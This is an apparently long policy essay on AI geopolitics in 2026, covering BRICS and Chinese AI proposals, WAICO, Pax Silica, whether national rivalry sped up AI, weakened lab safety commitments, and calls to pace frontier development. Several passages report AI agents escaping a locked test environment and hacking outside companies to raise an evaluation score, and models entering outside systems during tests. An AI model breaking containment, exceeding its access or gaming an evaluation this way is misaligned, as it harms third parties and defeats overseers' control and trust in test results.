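BRICS works by consensus, which the war with Iran made harder to reach. Iran had attacked the United Arab Emirates, a fellow member, in March 2026. When the foreign ministers met in New Delhi that May, they couldn't agree on a joint statement, so India issued a *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document* (2026) instead.

By 12 September the leaders had agreed on a text. It has 140 points, according to *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), and repeats the commitment to a central role for the United Nations. On AI it adds little to the Rio statement, which the leaders promised to implement. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes their call for cooperation to make AI accessible, safe and reliable. The digital threats they list include cybercrime, malicious software, disinformation and deepfakes. The passages on AI that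 Mint quotes don't mention superintelligence or loss of control.

The leaders also want a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", but the projects that go with it are modest, and none would give a member more chips to train a model. The leaders noted a proposal for a shared repository of digital public infrastructure and supported more talks about a feasibility study for undersea cables. They also agreed to consider a fund for startups, which is still conceptual according to *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda* (Abrar, 2026).

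### Xi's three proposals

Xi Jinping made a more concrete offer in New Delhi, proposing an open-source AI zone, a cloud platform for industry and an alliance to train engineers. BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.* describes the zone as a "community" where members would cooperate on building and using large language models. China would also hold seminars and training courses for members.

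The joint declaration didn't explicitly endorse the plan, so it remains a Chinese offer that individual members can accept or ignore. But the leaders praised both Shanghai's World AI Conference and India's February summit, according to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). India, the host, has little reason to promote the plan while it is building its own models. Russia is a more natural partner, since many of its companies already run Chinese models.

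At the 2024 summit in Kazan, Vladimir Putin had also proposed an alliance to coordinate AI strategies across BRICS and its partners, according to BRICS Business Magazine's *Silicon Diplomacy* (2025). The magazine is enthusiastic about cooperation, but the executives it interviewed complained about uneven infrastructure, differing rules and poor coordination between governments and companies.

Training engineers is the easiest of Xi's proposals to carry out because it costs little and Washington can't block it by withholding chips. Khalid points out that the training would also teach foreign engineers to work with Chinese tools. The cloud platform would matter most to countries that can download a model but can't afford to run it for millions of people. Khalid thinks it is the proposal most likely to be late. China's own laboratories are short of chips, so a platform for other BRICS countries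 would compete with them for hardware.

The zone adds less than its name suggests, because anyone can already download most Chinese models. It would be more useful if it included training data, code and help with local languages. It may also exclude the strongest systems. BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform notes that official Chinese commentary favoured restricting access to the most powerful features of AI models. Such restrictions may be sensible for safety, but they would leave other members dependent on China for the best AI.

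### Brazil and South Africa

Brazil's government presented a four-year AI plan in July 2024 worth 23 billion reais, then about $4 billion. That is more than three times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, although much of the Brazilian money is credit for companies. The plan includes a supercomputer meant to rank among the five most powerful in the world. Brazilian developers have relied heavily on foreign models. In 2023, for example, the company Maritaca AI built its first Sabiá models by further training existing ones, including Meta's LLaMA, on Portuguese text. BRICS Business Magazine reports that Brazilian companies have been relatively slow to adopt generative AI. D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* reports that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva used the Rio summit to argue that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires".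 He wants rules made through the United Nations. Brazil's computing plans also depend on the US government, because under the American remote-access rule of November 2026, advanced chips for Brazil need a licence unless an American company will be the end user.

South Africa has fewer AI resources. In August 2024 its communications department published a policy framework for discussion, with no budget. Cassava Technologies, a private company, said in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in its South African data centres, slightly fewer than Mistral used to train Large 4. The best-known South African language model is InkubaLM, from Lelapa AI in Johannesburg, which covers isiZulu, isiXhosa and three other African languages. It has 0.4 billion parameters, less than half the minimum for a large model under Russia's new law. Most AI use in the country is in banking. South Africa's position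 on AI governance is close to Brazil's. *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025), from the government news agency SAnews, reported that BRICS foreign ministers wanted AI governed under the United Nations, with meaningful participation from developing countries. Africa has only about 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to a figure Khalid cites, so South Africa could gain far more from access than it could lose from a limit on frontier training.

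### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai in late July 2025. Less than three weeks earlier, it had signed the Rio statement, which says that countries must avoid fragmentation and duplication in AI governance "at all costs". Beijing says it supports the United Nations' central role, but a separate body with its own members is hard to reconcile with the statement's call to avoid fragmentation and duplication.

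China's AI organisation started in July 2026 with 29 founding members and its headquarters in Shanghai. Business Standard names Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the founders, and Indonesia has also joined. In New Delhi, Xi invited BRICS countries to join, so at least some were not yet members.

China proposed three tasks for the organisation: cooperation on innovation, help for countries that are behind, and coordination of rules and technical standards. The work on standards could have practical effects fairly soon. If 30 countries adopted the same tests and paperwork for AI products, a company could prepare once and sell in all of them, and Chinese companies would benefit most if the tests suited their models. Enforcing a limit on frontier training would be much more intrusive, since inspectors would need access to data centres and training records.

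China has also given official grants or loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to figures from the research lab AidData cited by Business Standard. WAICO had far fewer founding countries, so joining hasn't been a condition for Chinese help.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain. The United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. Both are BRICS countries, as is China, the group's implicit target.

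Members hope for technology partnerships, factory jobs and a secure place in the supply chain. In return, Washington expects them to protect sensitive technology from countries it considers a threat, and to be loyal. The State Department told Business Standard that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while "substantively engaging" in efforts that promote "a competing vision for super intelligence".

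Because the administration uses that term for all AI, the warning could apply even to a country that adopts Chinese standards for school chatbots. But the word "substantively" lets Washington decide that sending a delegate to meetings in Shanghai is harmless.

Membership doesn't guarantee access to American AI either, as Britain and India found in June 2026. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Business Standard that access for countries such as Britain and Germany depends on "the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

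### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later, he signed his country up in Shanghai as a founding member of WAICO. The BRICS *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) also lists Kazakhstan as a partner country, which means it takes part in the group's work without being a full member.

Kazakhstan, a country of about 21 million people, can offer both sides minerals that the AI industry needs and cheap electricity for data centres. Earlier in 2026 its government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data centre valley". Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials. Xi met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in July to expand cooperation.

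In AI, Kazakhstan's American connection is probably harder to replace than its Chinese one. At Jensen Huang's price per gigawatt, $10 billion would buy about 170 to 200 megawatts, close to the first stage of Stargate UAE. Exports of Nvidia's best chips to Kazakhstan need an American licence, so Washington could punish the country by delaying a shipment, without expelling it from the supply-chain group. China could withdraw less in AI, because models that Kazakhstan has downloaded would keep working. But China is Kazakhstan's neighbour and one of its largest trading partners, so leaving the Chinese organisation would hurt Kazakhstan too.

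Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Business Standard that "everyone is hedging" but that her country is in a "very precarious spot". If Washington punishes Kazakhstan, it may lose a supplier of minerals and push the country towards China. If it does nothing, other governments will take the warning less seriously. Singapore, a member of Pax Silica, says it is considering joining WAICO. Indonesia already belongs to WAICO, and Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said the country should be able to be part of both.

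### Whether two groups make restraint easier

The United States and China could agree on a first pause without either group. Their companies train nearly all frontier models, and the two governments already have a direct dialogue on AI. The groups would matter later, when other countries could undermine a pause by letting laboratories move there or by starting large training runs themselves.

Pax Silica could help to prevent that. South Korea makes a large share of the memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies essential chipmaking materials and machines. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, these countries could refuse to supply anyone who broke it. China could use WAICO to explain the limit to governments that wouldn't trust an American explanation, and could promise them models for ordinary use. Having a negotiator on each side would then avoid many separate talks.

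The members of these groups haven't chosen the United States or China to negotiate for them. They joined for chips, investment, cheap models or a say in standards, and some would leave if membership began to require giving up AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that China needs to court third countries because the United States already has a network of allies, which gives "swing countries" some power. Each side can win them over by offering more AI, so it would be awkward for either to propose limiting it instead.

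BRICS can't easily negotiate for its members either, because they rely on different suppliers and struggled to agree on a foreign ministers' statement. Khalid also objects that limits drawn up by the leading laboratories would subject countries without a frontier laboratory to rules they had no part in negotiating. A pause that left the strongest models in American and Chinese hands would closely resemble the concentration of power that the Rio statement warns about.

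That objection is a stronger argument against how such limits are made than against restraint itself. Brazil and South Africa aren't close to training a frontier model, so a limit at the frontier would affect them little at first. They would probably care more about whether they could still buy chips for hospitals and schools and use the best existing models during the pause. An agreement that guaranteed both would be much more likely to win their support.

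The American warning against double membership makes this harder. A country that both sides trust could host talks or supply inspectors, and Kazakhstan and Singapore are plausible candidates because they deal with both. If Washington forces them to choose, it will lose possible go-betweens. For now, the two groups seem more likely to hinder a worldwide agreement than help it. Pax Silica's hold on the chip supply would, however, be very useful once an agreement existed.

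China will have a chance to change this in 2027, when it chairs BRICS and hosts the summit. Chinese state media have suggested that AI will be a main subject. If Beijing wants other countries to accept limits on frontier AI, it could propose a text that covers loss of control over AI as well as access to it.

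## Whether rivalry between countries has speeded up AI development

Foreign rivalry has clearly speeded up AI work in countries that are behind. There is less evidence that it has done so for the American companies at the frontier, and most of that evidence is about rivalry helping to weaken rules rather than helping to build models.

The best available evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without China or the United States. Researchers can check whether anything changed after a rival acted, or compare countries under more and less pressure. The reasons that politicians and executives give are weaker evidence, because warning about a rival is an effective way to seek funding.

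### When progress became faster

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The earlier rate was therefore about 8 points a year (15 ÷ 1.9). DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and Trump presented Stargate the next day, so neither caused an acceleration that began nine months earlier. They don't appear to have caused a second acceleration either, because Epoch AI later estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, using data to September 2026.

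Reasoning models are a more likely cause of faster AI development than rivalry between countries. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, when no foreign company had a comparable product to sell.

The timing doesn't altogether rule out an effect from rivalry. American talk of an AI race with China began in 2017, and the first broad chip controls came in 2022. Rivalry could also have helped keep progress steady, because each step forward has needed more computing power than the last. If fear of China motivated some of the spending on that computing power, progress would have slowed without it. Data centres take years to build, so most of Stargate's effect on models may still be to come.

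### Money raised in a rival's name

Transformer recounts that in 2017, before OpenAI had a product, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Warnings about China had more effect at the Pentagon, whose AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The increase benefited contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI, which had given such warnings. But $1.8 billion is less than half of 1% of the $410 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital projects in 2025. If rivalry speeded up American laboratories by bringing them more money, most of that money must have come from private investors.

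*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the need to stay competitive in an AI race serves to justify projects such as Stargate. But that need didn't necessarily cause them. Stargate's investors expect a return, and OpenAI needed data centres to serve its customers whatever China did. Before R1 or Stargate appeared, Microsoft had announced $80 billion of data-centre spending for its financial year.

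Rivalry probably matters more for permits. Biden and Trump both issued orders in 2025 to make it easier to build AI data centres, and both cited American leadership as the reason. Such orders could get large clusters built sooner where land and permits hold up construction, but nobody seems to have measured how much sooner.

The case is stronger in France, where the state would have little reason to support a national model if foreign companies didn't dominate the market. The Villani report of 2018 warned that France could become a "data colony". Wang (2025) recounts in *Generative AI-Making and State-Making* that Mistral, which wanted a partnership with Nvidia, later asked Macron for help in reaching Nvidia's leadership, and he called them.

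### A study of four countries

Zhenyu Wang, of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, tries to test whether perceived rivalry leads states to invest. He compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore using John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, in which a researcher picks cases that differ in most ways but share an outcome, then looks for what else they have in common. The outcome these four countries share is that the state has become more capable of supporting AI.

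For each country, Wang reads statements by leaders, governments and legislatures since 2017 to see how they perceived the competition. He then uses policy documents, national strategies and new institutions to rate four abilities of the state: to direct industry, to raise money and other resources, to provide services such as research networks, and to gather information. The United States, which names China as its rival, gets the highest rating on the first three. France, which objects to "technological hegemony" without naming a competitor, comes next in directing industry and raising money. Brazil, which has no clear rival, is rated only moderate on both. Wang concludes that states invest more when their elites perceive a sharper rivalry.

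The study can't establish whether rivalry has speeded up AI development. All four countries stepped up their AI efforts, so there is no case of a state that did little, whether or not it saw rivals. The release of ChatGPT is an obvious alternative explanation, because policy activity increased in all four countries afterwards, and Singapore's 2023 strategy begins with ChatGPT. The United States is also far richer than Brazil, which could explain much of the difference in their spending. All four countries get the same rating for gathering information, which is odd if rivalry drives these efforts.

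The measurements are also partly circular, because Wang uses official statements as evidence both of perceived rivalry and of the state's response. A minister who wants a budget will mention foreign competitors whether or not they are the reason for the spending. Wang also counts Stargate's $500 billion, most of it private money, as evidence of the American state's ability to raise resources.

Wang doesn't measure how fast anyone's models improve, so even a perfect version of the study would show only that rivalry makes states more active. The pattern he describes is plausible, and it fits France, India and Russia. But it is of little use for understanding frontier AI, where private companies do most of the spending, and he leaves out China.

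### What changed after DeepSeek R1

The weeks after R1's release are the best place to look for evidence that a foreign rival speeded up American companies. On 27 January 2025, as Nvidia's shares fell, Altman called R1 impressive and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, but R1 didn't change that date. OpenAI had already said, when it presented the model on 20 December, that it would launch around the end of January.

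R1 had more effect on what customers got. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, compared with $12 for its predecessor and $2.19 for R1. Industry prices were already falling quickly, so R1 explains only part of the cut. OpenAI also gave free ChatGPT users a reasoning model for the first time, a change Altman announced three days after R1 came out. In February it began showing users more of the model's reasoning, as R1 already did.

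The clearest change was in companies' willingness to release open models. Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and independent researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that Chinese open models prompted American companies, including OpenAI, to reconsider their policies on openness. Days after R1's release, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 the company released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

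Competition between American companies has affected release dates more visibly than rivalry between countries has. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI, and the company released GPT-5.2 within two weeks, reportedly ahead of schedule. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier because of ChatGPT.

DeepSeek also put pressure on other Chinese companies, so much of the "DeepSeek shock" was ordinary domestic competition. After DeepSeek released a cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its own by 97%. On 29 January 2025, the first day of the Lunar New Year, Alibaba released a new model and compared it with DeepSeek's V3.

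The political use of R1 is another reason for caution. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke it, and did so on the day DeepSeek released R1.

### What open weights spread

Open weights have saved trailing developers a lot of time. Russian and Emirati developers have built on Chinese models and designs, and Chinese companies had earlier benefited in the same way. For example, 01.AI built its 2023 model Yi on the architecture of Meta's Llama.

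It is less clear that rivalry between countries caused this openness. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that it contributed. Chip controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and the paper argues that this, together with doubts about access to closed models, may have raised the value of models that users can run and adapt themselves. Phenomenal World (2025) goes further, judging that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

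DeepSeek's founder has described the effect differently. At a debate reported by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted him as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were. The two views are compatible, because a laboratory can become more efficient during a shortage and still be slower than it would have been with more chips. The controls probably slowed the training of Chinese models while encouraging Chinese companies to share what they had.

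Chinese openness can also help the leading American laboratories, which can read DeepSeek's papers and apply the methods with far more chips. The American laboratories publish much less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing the "competitive landscape" as well as safety. Its main competitors then were American. Rendall and colleagues expect a race between countries to increase secrecy further, which would slow the spread of knowledge and make it harder for researchers to work together on safety.

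### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under it, the company would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a set threshold, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release until matching safeguards were ready.

Anthropic's promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards always had an exception for competitors, which grew over time. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the promise and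 relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That worry is reasonable, but it makes Anthropic's remaining promise very weak, because the leading laboratories are usually only a few months apart and Anthropic will rarely have a lead that it considers significant.

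This is good evidence that competition loosens safety commitments, but poor evidence that foreign competition in particular does. The exception originally covered a rogue state and was later widened to cover any competitor. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, which could still deny it a significant lead if every Chinese laboratory closed.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause training may not have speeded up development yet. The company isn't known to have paused training while the promise was in force. In May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold, it added the stronger safeguards and released the model. Even after dropping the promise, it gave only a controlled group access to its first Mythos model, as Gold and Holmes (2026) report in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. But a promise to pause matters most when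 pausing is expensive, and by then it may be too late to restore it.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Two months earlier, Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, for a reason more closely tied to rivalry between countries. Two of its executives pointed to a global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead. Google's change affects how its AI can be used more than how quickly it develops AI.

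### Government rules and the lead over China

Foreign rivalry has had a more direct effect on American rules. Trump was originally due to sign his executive order on early government access to advanced models in May 2026. One version allowed the government up to 90 days, while some companies preferred about 14, according to Gold and Holmes. Trump called off the signing ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and that he didn't want to endanger that lead, according to Binkley (2026) in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*.

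Trump had signed an order with a 30-day limit by 2 June, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). If the 90-day limit was still in the text in May, the change could save a company up to 60 days per model, which is a lot when open-weight models trail by about four months. The actual saving is probably smaller because the review is voluntary.

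Trump may also have had other reasons for the delay. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) cites a Semafor report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had pushed for it. Musk and Zuckerberg run AI companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a long review would cost them money even if China had no AI industry.

Other officials have used the same argument. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that in military AI, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He explicitly accepted a known danger because of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulation in both American parties.

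Rivalry can also delay a release. American customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of an order reportedly aimed at foreign military intelligence.

### Who gains from talk of a race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race between countries is largely a story told by people who profit from it. As quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he says the strongest version of the story assumes that AI will speed up AI research and that, beyond a certain point, the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He thinks such a point may well come, but he rejects the claim that China is racing towards it as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

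He and three co-authors followed this with a 2026 paper on how technology companies use the story, and one of the four summarises the paper in Transformer. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data.

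The article also criticises people close to its publisher, Transformer. The author discloses that Transformer's main funder paid for think tanks that helped shape Biden's chip controls.

These examples show that companies use the argument, but not that it works. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but he mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies a recurring belief that American AI companies serve the national interest. Senators were therefore probably receptive to the argument, though hearings can't show how they would have voted without it.

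If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, real competition from China has done little to speed up American laboratories. He and Loke write that the race to general AI "is being run between U.S. companies", with China as the excuse. In that case, American companies would have built much the same models without Chinese AI, perhaps under stricter rules. Niall Ferguson of the Hoover Institution disagrees. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Under either view, competition among companies could be the main reason AI development has sped up.

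### What survey experiments show

An experiment could test whether talk of China changes voters' minds about a safety rule or pause. Researchers would ask a sample of voters the same question, mention China to a random half of them, and compare the two groups' answers.

The closest well-known study is *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, randomly giving respondents a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or no argument. The messages barely changed opinions. Respondents tended to agree both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China. Only those who had read about the dangers of a race clearly preferred cooperation.

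This is weak support for the idea that the race argument persuades the public. But the survey predates ChatGPT, its questions covered military spending and cooperation instead of regulation or a pause, and every respondent saw a mention of China. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. That poll wasn't an experiment, so it can't show how mentioning China affects opinion. The race argument may matter mostly in Washington, where it needs to convince only a few hundred people.

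### The evidence by country and channel

Without foreign rivals, France and India would probably have spent much less on national models. The Emirates might have waited longer for American chips, which Washington supplied to draw them away from China. Russia would have better hardware without the sanctions that followed its war, so conflict has mostly delayed its progress. China might have been slower to build its own chip industry, but its laboratories would have had more and better chips. Rivalry with the United States may well have slowed the development of Chinese frontier models on balance.

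| Channel | Evidence that foreign rivalry speeded up the followers | Evidence that it speeded up the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Money | strong for state programmes | weak, since most of the money is private and seeks profit |
| Releases and prices after R1 | moderate, but partly competition within China | moderate for prices and openness, weak for release dates |
| Open weights | strong that they helped, moderate that rivalry caused the openness | weak |
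| Safety commitments | little evidence | moderate for government rules, weak for Anthropic's promise |

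## The calls to slow down in 2026 and how governments answered

In the summer and autumn of 2026, people who build the most advanced American models asked for help slowing development, and no government agreed. Mistral accused its American rivals of protecting their own position, China's foreign ministry rejected a slowdown, and President Trump opposed any global regulation. Governments accepted smaller measures, including outside audits and a channel for reporting incidents, but these still allow companies to train stronger models.

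### The letter of July

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, soon counted 1,224 names and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. An AI system that can do research could help build a better successor, which would work even faster, and people might no longer have time to check the results.

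The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress, because no company or country can slow the field down alone. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". One such tool would be a reliable way to verify that a rival's data centres aren't secretly training a stronger model. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories didn't ask anyone to stop or pause. A company could endorse their request without changing its own plans, which probably helps explain why two companies did so that quickly.

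Two sets of incidents prompted the appeals. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month Anthropic also described three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' real systems during tests, according to Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026).

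Earlier appeals had asked for more. An open letter in March 2023 called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A statement from October 2025, which had over 50,000 signatories by the Center for AI Safety's count, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer a general slowdown but none wants to slow down alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI said after the July incident that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a common pacing framework. Their letter, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), also urged the laboratories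 to work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities.

### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published on 12 September. He gives two reasons for slowing down now. He writes that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it has begun to help build the next generation. The July incident also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do enormous damage. He fears that within six to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

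He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law.
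3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

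Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe while training continues. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. They can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

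American laboratories would find it hard to gain that year without giving up their lead. Suppose models would reach a critical level in two years at today's speed. If American laboratories slowed down by a third, they would need three years, which would give Amodei the year he wants. But a Chinese laboratory that started four months behind and kept up today's speed would get there in two years and four months, eight months before the Americans.

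Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distilling American models, they would also slow down somewhat when the Americans did, though nobody knows by how much.

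In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier. Only the last two would directly slow development. He also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

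### Mistral's refusal and Macron's comparison with toys

Mistral rejected the calls for a slowdown within a week. In a statement, the company accused some incumbents of using the moment "to consolidate their market position" through rules that would favour them (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, told the same reporters that he could see the self-interest in "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place".

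German responses were similar. The digital ministry said stopping AI development was unrealistic because Europe needs digital sovereignty. Daniel Abbou, who heads the country's AI industry association, considered the debate irrelevant for European companies because they first have to catch up.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, went further in an interview on 29 September, saying the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", Constantin reports. He thinks companies need systems that can contain AI agents. Mistral gives its business customers tools to monitor their agents and has no plans to slow down.

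If the July attack was a failure of containment, better containment is an obvious remedy. But it may become harder to achieve as models improve, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked environment. Mistral's own approach also has a gap, because it publishes its weights and can't monitor what people do with downloaded copies of Large 4, which is relatively good at hacking.

President Emmanuel Macron took the danger more seriously than his finance minister. In his video of 15 November, he said that people had good reason to worry about losing control of AI. He called for audits and for certification before release, "roughly as we do for toys", according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus. Focus quotes him as speaking about AI in general, while ABC Color mentioned only models meant for children. The comparison with toys fits the narrower reading better, but his remark about losing control would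 make little sense if he meant only children's chatbots.

Certification for children's products would barely affect Mistral, which sells mainly to businesses. Requiring a certificate for every frontier model would delay each release and go beyond the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the largest models to assess risks but not to get approval first. Even this broader requirement would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI's agents were running on an unreleased research model. The comparison with toys also sets a weak standard, because EU rules let most toymakers certify their own products against common standards.

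Macron did not propose slowing down, and he used the same video to ask for his gigawatt of computing power.

### What EU leaders said about risk in Dublin

The leaders of the 27 EU countries had discussed both subjects in Dublin two days earlier. They heard from Mensch and from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and has warned that AI poses profound risks to humanity. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings as president of the European Council, concluded that Europe must "maximise the opportunities" of AI and control its risks, as Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports.

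On safety, the leaders discussed children's rights, elections, cyberattacks, the market power of a few companies and international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Costa said people will trust AI only if oversight is clear. He thinks the EU's experience with the AI Act could help shape international standards, and named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places to promote them.

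The leaders at the European summit did not decide on any limit. Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026), citing Le Monde, notes that the meeting was not meant to produce immediate decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* adds that a social summit in 2027 will focus on AI's effects on society.

Estonia and Finland made the most practical safety proposal. Before the meeting, they asked for a common European system for responding to serious AI incidents, according to SITA's *EÚ nechce prehrať preteky v umelej inteligencii* (2026). Europe has a direct interest in such a system because Hugging Face, the main victim in July, is a French-American company. At present, a European government would have to rely on whatever an American laboratory chose to disclose.

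The G20, one of Costa's three forums, looks unpromising for now. Trump hosts its summit in Miami in December 2026, and his government has asked the group not to govern AI, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

### China and the other BRICS governments

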